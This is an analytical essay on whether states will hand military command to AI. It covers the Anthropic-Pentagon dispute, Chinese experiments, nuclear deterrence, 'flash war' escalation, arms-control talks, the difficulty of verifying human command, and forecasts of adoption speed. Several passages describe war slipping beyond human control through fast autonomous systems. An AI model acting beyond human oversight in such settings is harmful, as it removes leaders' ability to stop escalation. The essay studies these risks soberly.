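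Foreign governments are more likely to notice talk of a race than the paperwork. A Chinese planner who reads Hegseth's memo will probably raise his estimate of $q$, even if the Pentagon is years from handing over any command.

Spending is a poor guide to how close a state is to handing over command, because planning software costs far less than aircraft. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about 1.4% of the total, mostly for drones. The request came out in mid-2025, before Hegseth's strategy, so spending has probably risen since.

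### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services, so that suppliers can't forbid legal uses. Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. After months of negotiations failed, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

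The courts have split on the two designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and on October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to one, because it has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.

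Much of the dispute is about what belongs in $x$. Anthropic worries about attacks that should not happen, because it says AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The appeals court's majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Both are harms from malfunction, and reducing one could increase the other.

The dispute has less to do with AI command than it may seem. An AI strategist could plan a whole campaign for human pilots without obviously breaking either of Anthropic's restrictions. If one company refuses to supply a model for weapons, the Pentagon can look for another that will.

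### China's AI commander

There is less public evidence about China. Its 2019 defense white paper said "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and Chinese military writers now discuss "intelligentized" warfare, in which every part of a force uses AI. Humans could still command such a force, and the writers disagree about how far the change should go.

The best-known Chinese experiment took place at the Joint Operations College of the National Defense University. In June 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers there had built an "AI commander" to stand in for human commanders in large computer war games, because senior officers were rarely available to play. They modeled its personality on an experienced strategist and limited its memory to imitate human forgetfulness, so they were trying to copy a general rather than surpass one. They kept the program in the laboratory.

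Chinese doctrine holds that the Communist Party commands the army, which is a reason not to let software command it. But the doctrine could also become a reason to hand command to software. Xi Jinping has removed many senior generals since 2023, and a leader who distrusts his officers might prefer a commander he thinks will always obey.

In October 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China and the United States should keep AI development under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). His statement was about AI in general and doesn't show what China's army plans. But there is no good public evidence that China is about to hand over command, so the premise that a rival will do so remains a forecast.

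### How a state could refuse

A nuclear power could probably keep human command without facing ruin. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), two Carnegie Endowment scholars argue that a country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack can limit what even a much stronger rival demands of it. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States still can't force Russia to give up something it would risk nuclear war to keep.

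To remove this protection, an AI would have to help find nearly all of the weapons at once. If it had an independent 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines, it would have a 60% chance of finding all ten. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender also has cheap ways to make the search harder, such as playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, covering roads with netting or parking dummy launchers. The attacker can't rehearse on the real target. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a president would launch hundreds of nuclear weapons because an AI had reported the location of every target.

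They see cyberattacks on the links between leaders and weapons as a more plausible danger. Even a delay might give an attacker time to destroy the launchers. They also think periods when AI improves faster than states adapt could be dangerous, partly because an adversary may not notice that American intelligence analysis has suddenly become much better.

In the game, a refusing state with a secure nuclear deterrent might score 1 against an AI-commanded rival instead of 0. The rival would gain less, perhaps scoring $3.5-x$ instead of $4-x$. A state would then benefit from following its rival only if $x$ were below 1, and from handing over command first only if $x$ were below 0.5. But a nuclear threat is most believable when a country's survival is at stake. It is less useful in a dispute over one province, and nuclear weapons didn't prevent the United States' defeat in Vietnam or Afghanistan.

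Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and many rely on an ally that has them. An ally can also supply warning of attacks, missiles and spare aircraft. If the ally puts AI in command of its own forces, a country that relies on it may still control its own brigades while the ally's AI determines the course of the war.

Geography gives some countries more time to decide than others. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest point, so an invasion fleet sailing at 15 knots would need almost five hours to cross. That is long enough for people to approve an attack on the fleet, but they would not have time to approve the interception of each missile aimed at Taiwan. A country whose capital is near a flat land border has much less time.

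Cheap defenses can make it expensive for an attacker to use an AI's speed. Suppose a defender protects each real launcher with nine decoys that cost $20,000 apiece. An attacker who can't tell the decoys from the launcher needs ten missiles to be sure of hitting it. If each missile costs $1 million, the defender has spent $180,000 to make the attacker spend an extra $9 million. An AI that learned to recognize the decoys would remove most of that benefit, so the defender would have to keep changing them.

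The refusing state could also attack what its rival's AI depends on by jamming the links to the drones, feeding false reports to the sensors or breaking into the data centers. An army whose staff has forgotten how to plan may have little to fall back on when its software fails. But such attacks could lead an AI with incomplete information to widen the war.

### Escalation by accident

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND Corporation report by Yuna Wong and colleagues, describes a war game about a future crisis in East Asia. Players signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their forces had, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. This was a single game with imagined technology, so it gives little idea of how likely such an outcome is.

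In 2021, AI researcher Andrew Critch described a more extreme danger, which he called a "flash war". In his scenario, AI systems on each side make hair-trigger commitments to retaliate. Something sets one of them off, and the fighting moves too fast for people to stop it.

The term recalls the stock market's "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down about 9% at its lowest point, much of it within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, but rival armies have no equivalent institution that can pause them both.

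A clash grows when each side answers an attack with a larger one, and the speed of the replies determines how long leaders have to change that pattern. Suppose one side fires a missile by mistake, and each side then answers every attack with 1.5 times as many missiles. The tenth reply will contain about 58 missiles. If each reply takes six hours, leaders have 60 hours to telephone each other before then. If each takes ten seconds, they have 100 seconds. But if each side answers with 0.8 times as many missiles, the exchange dies out at any speed.

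Mistaken shots are likely if forces meet often enough. In 2003, Patriot batteries made about one such mistake per 20,000 flights. At that rate, rival drones that met 100,000 times a year would wrongly fire on each other about five times a year.

Leaders could end up in a flash war by misjudging what their AI is good at. An AI good enough to run a war should be able to foresee a flash war and warn them, which suggests that one would require either poor AI or reckless leaders. But even careful leaders might see their AI excel at logistics and air combat and assume it must also be good at crises, which are too rare to test it much. The AI could then recommend a hair-trigger threat as its best estimate of how to deter the enemy, and the leaders could accept it in good faith. Once the shooting started, they might also think that overriding the AI was more dangerous than leaving it alone.

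The game leaves out part of this harm, because it counts malfunctions only against the state that hands over command, while a flash war would hurt both. Suppose $x$ is 0.5 and each handover also takes 1 point from the rival. Blue can't avoid the harm from Red's AI by keeping human command, so it still does better by handing over, and so does Red. Both now score 0.5 instead of 1.5. An agreement would therefore benefit both states more than either would conclude by counting only the faults of its own AI.

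### Geneva and Shenzhen

In November 2026, the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The members decide by consensus, so a few states can block new rules.

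The talks ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. An expert group will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterward whether to make it binding. The legal news site Jurist reported that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

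In September 2025, 42 countries said the experts' draft was a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But a treaty can't reassure Blue unless Red joins it. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, which few generals would want.

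The Geneva talks, like Directive 3000.09, are about weapons, so any resulting treaty would probably not cover an AI that planned the war and sent orders to human pilots.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. China's account of an earlier meeting in September also mentioned keeping AI under human control (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). But neither government has explained how the November understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A broader agreement looks unlikely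 for now, since Trump rejected global regulation of AI during the same trip (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

Bessent's wording is loose enough that Lacey's plan might comply. In that plan, people decide whether to start a war and AI runs it from then on, so a human being would be involved in launching the operation. Bessent also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which sounds stricter, but he didn't say which actions are major.

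Even a vague promise could help if $x$ is between 1 and 2. With $x$ at 1.5, a promise that lowered Blue's estimate of $q$ from 60% to 40% would change its best choice. But Blue has reason to doubt the promise, because a state that secretly intends to hand over still wants its rival to keep human command, since $4-x$ is more than $2-x$. Honest and dishonest states would therefore make the same promise, so Blue needs some way to check it.

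### Checking who is in command

Inspectors can count missiles, but they would find it harder to verify that a human commands a drone. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union photographed each other's missile silos by satellite, and later treaties let inspectors visit bases. A drone under human command looks the same as one under AI command, and a software update can change one into the other within minutes. An inspector who watched an officer approve targets one day would therefore learn little about whether an officer would approve them the next.

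Access to the software might not settle the question either. Inspectors would have to understand a very large program and confirm it was the one the army used. The inspected state would also have good reason to refuse access, because an enemy with a copy of its AI could search it for blind spots, as researchers did with the Go program KataGo.

How an army's forces behave gives some evidence of whether people are in command. If 400 groups of drones changed direction within two seconds of each other, people probably didn't choose the new targets one by one. But an army could add delays during exercises and remove them in a war. It could also keep people in command in good faith while having an AI ready to take over, and switch to the AI on the first day of fighting. Inspectors would find nothing wrong in peacetime, because the state would not yet have broken its promise.

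Slow detection makes cheating more tempting. Suppose Blue and Red play the game every year with $x$ at 0.5. A state that secretly hands over command scores 3.5 a year instead of 3. Once its rival finds out and follows, both score 1.5. If the rival finds out after a year, the cheat has gained half a point and then scores 1.5 points a year less than if both had kept complying. If the rival takes ten years to find out, the cheat gains five points before losing anything, and it may have won a war by then.

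Rivals can follow some useful rules without inspecting each other's software. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which barred their navies from simulating attacks on each other's ships and set rules for maneuvering near them. Each side could see violations for itself. Rivals could also keep armed drones a certain distance apart, announce large exercises and maintain a direct line between headquarters. They could require physical keys, held by people, for the weapons most likely to start a larger war, and let inspectors examine the locks. Neither side would learn from such rules who was planning the other's campaign, but the rules could make an accidental war less likely even if both sides had handed over command.

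## How quickly the change could come

Forecasters disagree about how much time governments have to negotiate rules like these. Some expect AI to run the decisive battles of a major war soon after 2030, while others think that could take several decades. They disagree partly about how fast AI will improve, but at least as much about factories, armed forces and wars.

### Four clocks

It helps to keep four clocks apart:

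- Ability: the time until AI can plan and run a campaign better than a good headquarters.
- Production: the time until a state has enough automated weapons to fight that way.
- Adoption: the time until an armed force has changed its staffs, training and rules to make use of both.
- Discovery: the time until a battle shows that human command has become a serious disadvantage.

AI ability, production and adoption must all advance far enough before a human-led state can lose a war in the way Lacey describes. Suppose each has a 50% chance of doing so by 2035. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them do is 12.5%. If one breakthrough would settle all three, such as AI that also designs the factories and reorganizes the staffs, the chance is close to 50%. Much of the gap between fast and slow forecasts seems to come from different assumptions about how closely the three are linked.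 The shift in the military balance doesn't depend on anyone discovering it, so governments may find out only later.

### The case for a few years

Lacey's Small Wars Journal essay is about wars "beyond 2030". He estimates when AGI will arrive using forecasts from the heads of AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects it in 2029 or 2030 and Sam Altman of OpenAI before 2030, while Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei think it may come in 2026 or early 2027. Lacey doubles the longest wait, in case the forecasts are too optimistic, and arrives at 2035 for AGI. He also says that a version specialized in war "may arrive before Christmas", though no public sign of one had appeared by early December.

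Doubling is a rough allowance for error, and even some people who expect fast progress are less certain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that his median date for AGI was 2029. He put the chance of AGI within a decade at 80 to 90%, which leaves a 10 to 20% chance that it won't arrive by 2035.

Kokotajlo relies partly on a trend in programming. At the time, AI could reliably complete coding tasks that take a person about an hour, and the length of task it could complete was doubling every six months. If that continued, AI would reliably complete 30-hour tasks in early 2028 and month-long tasks (about 167 working hours, or 7.4 doublings) in spring 2029. By August 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had already completed the 30-hour robotics task that Nichols cites, so AI may be ahead of the trend, though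 one task is weak evidence. Success at long coding tasks is also a poor guide to how well AI can judge what an enemy cabinet will do.

Christiano guessed at a wider range, somewhere between 3 and 30 years, for the change from a world that is already "kind of weird" to one that machines change faster than people can follow. His 2021 story covers this change in roughly three years, which he thought was a bit fast. The pace would depend on the technology, on regulation, and on whether competition between the United States and China led both to adopt AI quickly.

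The change could come quickly, partly because software can reach a whole force at once. Training a second good general takes decades, but copying a program takes minutes. The Pentagon's chatbot service, GenAI.mil, gained 1.5 million users in six months, according to Nichols. Most of them presumably use it for memos and spreadsheets rather than for command, but the Pentagon could deliver a planning tool through the same kind of network.

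AI may also speed up AI research. Lacey expects the time between new models to shrink from months to days and finally to minutes. Suppose the next generation takes six months, and each later one takes a fraction $k$ of the time the previous one took. Even an unlimited number of generations would then take only

$$\frac{6}{1-k} \text{ months.}$$

The total is one year if each generation takes half as long as the last, and five years if each takes 90% as long. If AI saves no time ($k = 1$), the total has no limit. A shortage of computing power would probably end the series early, as Lacey partly accepts.

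The evidence on how much time AI saves is mixed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see rapid progress on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended work. They had leading AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which would show whether the gap is closing.

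War could remove much of the remaining caution. An officer who deploys a faulty program in peacetime can lose their career, but in a war for survival, leaving a useful program switched off may seem worse. E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* cites Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an example of war speeding up changes in doctrine and organization. Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, agrees in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that a total war with a country like China would lower most of the barriers to military AI. But Steckler warns that by then it might be too late, because an army would still need to redesign its doctrine, training and supply chains.

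### Robots that build robots

An AI strategist also needs weapons to command. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates how fast factories could multiply if robots did all the work, including building more robots. Researchers at Forethought have also called this an "industrial explosion."

Binder starts with US government tables from 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminum plant, for example, buys ore, electricity and machinery. Today a new factory is useless without people to staff it, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. With robot workers, a country could put nearly all its output into growth, and Binder finds that physical output would double about once a year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two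 years. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

A robot would also pay for itself quickly. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labor costing $30 an hour earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

The start would be slower, because there are few robots today and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects the economy's total output to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four years. Robot production could rise from almost nothing to roughly tens of millions a year within a few years. Kokotajlo imagines companies converting car factories to make robots under the management of superintelligent AI, about five times as fast as the United States mobilized in the Second World War. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in April 1941 and was finishing about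 one B-24 an hour by mid-1944, just over three years later. At five times that speed, the same work would take about eight months.

Binder points out that once output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. By Lanchester's square law, four times as many equally good drones make a force 16 times as strong. A rival would need AI command that made each of its drones 16 times as effective to match it. So if one country automated its factories well before another, it might hardly matter who commanded the drones. The lead would matter less at the beginning, because if the first doubling takes four years, a two-year lead brings only about 1.4 times the production.

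All of this depends on AGI. Binder says current systems are not close to it, and that nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

Building a large drone force may not require AGI. Using human workers, Ukraine increased its drone output fivefold from 2023 to 2025, doubling it about every ten months. Lacey argues that American industry, once geared for war, could make hundreds of millions of drones. By his figures, Ukraine makes eight million a year and America's economy is 125 times larger, so proportional American output would be a billion. But Ukraine relies heavily on Chinese parts, and Steckler says American mass production would need substitutes that don't yet exist. The Pentagon's Replicator program, which began in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but delivered only hundreds.

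### The case for decades

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that it might take several decades before war begins to move beyond human control. He compares the change to cars, which gained smart cruise control, lane keeping and automatic parking one at a time. Militaries are similarly automating separate tasks, such as finding targets and presenting information to commanders. He thinks they are often conservative about bigger changes, partly because they never really know what will work until they fight a war.

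Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft identification experiment with Kahn, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how fast an armed force adopts a new way of fighting depends on whether it has the money to buy or build the technology and whether its organization can change its recruiting, training and operations. Costly hardware spreads slowly because few countries can afford it. A cheap innovation can also spread slowly if it threatens the people who run an armed force.

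Judged by cost alone, AI should spread quickly. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, notes that software usually spreads faster than hardware, and technology with commercial uses faster than technology with only military ones. But he expects resistance to any use of AI that changes which jobs carry the most status. He gives the example of the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, which the US military did not fund for production. Software that sorts drone footage met less resistance because it threatened no senior specialty. By this reasoning, generals could find AI command very hard to accept even if it is cheap to buy, since they would have to approve their own replacement.

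Even software that threatened nobody took years to spread. The Pentagon began developing Maven in 2017, and NATO announced only in August 2026 that its version was fully operational, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). But upgrades can be much faster than the first installation. Steckler cites an intelligence official who said image recognition raised the number of targets the system could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. An armed force that already has Maven in its headquarters might therefore move from recommendations to automatic orders much faster than it moved from paper maps to Maven.

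Steckler counts eight kinds of barrier to the change, including technical problems, culture, bureaucracy and industry. In one example of bureaucratic delay, the US Army took 12 years, from 2013 to 2025, to replace a fitness test of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run. Other barriers are technical. The best object-recognition models that fit on a small device perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions, and models that can reason about what they see are too slow for combat. A larger drone could carry a better computer, but it would cost more, so an army could afford to lose fewer of them.

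Testing and procurement also cause delay, but they may not stop the change. If companies release a better model every three months and military approval takes six, which is within the range Courtney found, the military will stay two models behind. This lag matters little if a rival has the same delay, but it would matter a great deal if the rival had no such delay and AI began to improve as fast as Lacey expects.

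Some delay may be useful. An article in War on the Rocks defends the Pentagon's "slow and steady" approach, arguing that the department has usually overcorrected when it has built its forces around a technology that looked transformative. In the late 1950s, for instance, the US Army reorganized its divisions for nuclear battlefields, then abandoned the design within a few years.

Kapoor and his colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. The essay explicitly leaves out military AI, and armed forces may well be different, because an army that adopts AI late could lose a war, while a hospital that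 does so loses little to its competitors. But most armies go decades without fighting a serious rival, so they can put off change for a long time without suffering for it.

In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor, from the slow camp, and members of Kokotajlo's team, from the fast camp, both expect that through at least 2029 AI will remain unsuitable for work that demands very high reliability, unless a strong form of AGI arrives first. War planning is presumably such work, although a desperate government might accept less reliability.

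A human-led state could lose to the first serious rival that adopts AI command, so the average speed of adoption may be the wrong thing to measure. If five countries each have an independent 10% chance of adopting it by a given year, the chance that at least one does is 41%. Scharre told Rodriguez that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition", in which an autocracy might have less trouble with bureaucratic inertia. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College, warns that American advantages will shrink if rivals field and revise their systems faster. Steckler may therefore be right about American bureaucracy, but that would give Americans little reassurance.

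### Carriers and tanks

Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in September 1918. The Royal Navy was committed to battleships, and Horowitz explains that it first valued carriers mainly because their aircraft could spot targets for the battleships' guns. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and saw that a carrier could strike on its own. Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. In May 1942, more than 23 years after *Argus* was completed, two fleets fought in the Coral Sea without either side's ships seeing the other's.

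The United States built carriers quickly once the war had settled the argument over them. It entered the war with seven large carriers and had about 100 of all sizes by 1945. Learning to operate carriers took longer than building them. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that China had been working on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent, and that the Soviet Union had tried for decades and failed.

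Tanks took about as long. Britain first used them in September 1916. In May 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, but France spread many of its tanks among the infantry. Germany concentrated its tanks in divisions with good radios and supported them from the air. These divisions reached the English Channel ten days after the attack began, and France signed an armistice within six weeks. France had the technology but had not found the best way to use it, and Scharre thinks finding the best use usually matters most.

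Tanks and carriers both fit his forecast of decades better than Lacey's. But I don't expect two famous examples to settle the question, and neither could help design its successors or write the manual for its own use, as AI might.

### How long a fleet takes to change

Old equipment slows the change even after a military decides to make it. Suppose a type of equipment lasts $L$ years, the military replaces the oldest units first, and every replacement is automated. After $t$ years the automated share is $t/L$, so half the fleet is automated after $L/2$ years. The lifetimes below are illustrative.

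| Equipment | Life | Share replaced each year | Half automated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warships | 40 years | 2.5% | 20 years |
| Aircraft | 20 years | 5% | 10 years |
| Trucks | 10 years | 10% | 5 years |
| Small attack drones | 1 month | The whole fleet, 12 times | About 2 weeks |

Factories also need time to change. If drone makers take six months to switch to automated models, front-line units will have switched about a month later. An army that relies on small drones could therefore make the change within a year of war, while the same country's navy would still be sailing ships built before the war.

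Refitting existing weapons speeds up the change. If an air force replaces 5% of its aircraft with automated ones each year and converts another 5%, half of its aircraft will be automated after five years. Some conversions need only new software. Horowitz gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone that people fly remotely. Rapid growth also speeds up the change. In Binder's automated economy, where the stock of machines doubles each year, half of all machines are less than a year old, so it hardly matters how long the old ones last.

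An AI strategist doesn't have to wait for any of this, because it can send orders to human crews. A navy with 40-year-old ships could put AI in command of them as soon as its admirals agreed.

### Gradual change, sudden discovery

Even if AI improves steadily, the change may look abrupt in battle. Suppose two forces of 1,000 drones each, one commanded by humans and the other by AI, fight under Lanchester's square law until one is destroyed. Each AI-led drone starts out 80% as effective as a human-led one and becomes 20% more effective every year.

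| Year | Effectiveness of AI-led drones | Winner | Winner's surviving drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | Human-led force | 447 |
| 1 | 0.96 | Human-led force | 200 |
| 2 | 1.15 | AI-led force | 363 |
| 3 | 1.38 | AI-led force | 526 |

Effectiveness rises by the same percentage each year, but the winner changes between the first year and the second. Real battles are messier, and the loser can usually retreat, so the reversal would probably be less clear-cut. Still, a government that last tested its forces in year 0 would have good reason to trust human command, and that trust would be mistaken two years later.

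Peacetime rivals may not know how far the change has gone, because each can see its own exercises but little of the other's. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, discusses whether the greatest danger lies in this ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. If two rivals are equal and each is independently as likely to overrate itself as to underrate itself, there is a one in four chance that both think they are ahead, which could make them too willing to fight. There is the same chance that both think they are behind, in which case they may rush to hand over command to AI.

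The largest battlefield test so far, the American air campaign against Iran in 2026, gives little reason to rush. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed there even with AI's help. Steckler also finds that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but did not bring strategic success. People chose the strategy and AI helped them find targets, so the campaign shows that faster targeting is not enough to win a war. It did not test an AI strategist, and Iran had nothing comparable.

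Horowitz's view shows how quickly a judgment can change. In 2018 he wrote that no military had yet used AI in a way that counted as military innovation. On the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he said that recent wars definitively showed a change in the character of warfare. He meant "precise mass", large numbers of cheap and accurate weapons, so he saw a change in weapons, not in who commands them.

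### Forecasts and signs to watch

Forecasts that seem to conflict are often about different things. CNAS (2026) expects armed forces to adopt AI agents over the next few years, for work ranging from logistics to offensive cyber operations. This is compatible with Scharre's forecast of several decades, because using agents for such tasks does not put AI in command of a war. Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, looks beyond the next few decades to battlefields that humans could neither survive nor understand.

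| Author | Date | Prediction | Main assumption, stated or implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelenskyy | 2026 | AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 | War keeps speeding up drone software |
| CNAS | April 2026 | Militaries adopt AI agents over the next few years | Agents become useful across many kinds of work |
| Kokotajlo, interviewed by Rodriguez | September 2025 | AGI around 2029, then a rapid build-up of robots | AI speeds up its own research |
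| Lacey, Small Wars Journal | August 2026 | AI runs decisive early battles after 2030; AGI by 2035 | Armed forces and factories keep up with AI |
| Kapoor and Kokotajlo's team | 2025 | AI unsuitable for high-reliability work through at least 2029 | No strong AGI before then |
| Christiano | 2021 | 3 to 30 years from a "kind of weird" world to runaway change | Competition and regulation set much of the pace |
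| Binder | August 2026 | Physical output doubles about yearly after a slower start; no date for AGI | Robots can do all the necessary work |
| Steckler | August 2026 | Slow adoption in peacetime, faster in a total war | Most barriers are organizational or political |
| Kapoor and colleagues | November 2026 | Society changes more slowly than AI improves; no date | Institutions remain the bottleneck |
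| Scharre, 80,000 Hours | October 2025 | War may outrun human control after several decades | Militaries automate one task at a time |
| Zweibelson | 2023 | People leave some battlefields after the next few decades | Machines far surpass human abilities |

Lacey's dates seem possible for air and missile battles between the best-equipped states, but they require all the clocks to run fast together. Scharre's seem more likely for whole armies, unless a major war comes first. The following signs would point toward the faster forecasts, and outsiders could see most of them:

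- AI-led staffs repeatedly beat experienced human staffs in exercises with equal forces, and the military rewrites its doctrine as a result.
- Headquarters begin using new AI models within days of their release, without separate military tests.
- An army buys large numbers of armed drones that have no controls for a pilot.
- Drone production keeps doubling while the factories employ fewer people.
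- Armed forces cut planning staffs and stop promoting officers for their skill at planning.
- In a real war, hundreds of units repeatedly change targets together within seconds, and the side that does this keeps winning.
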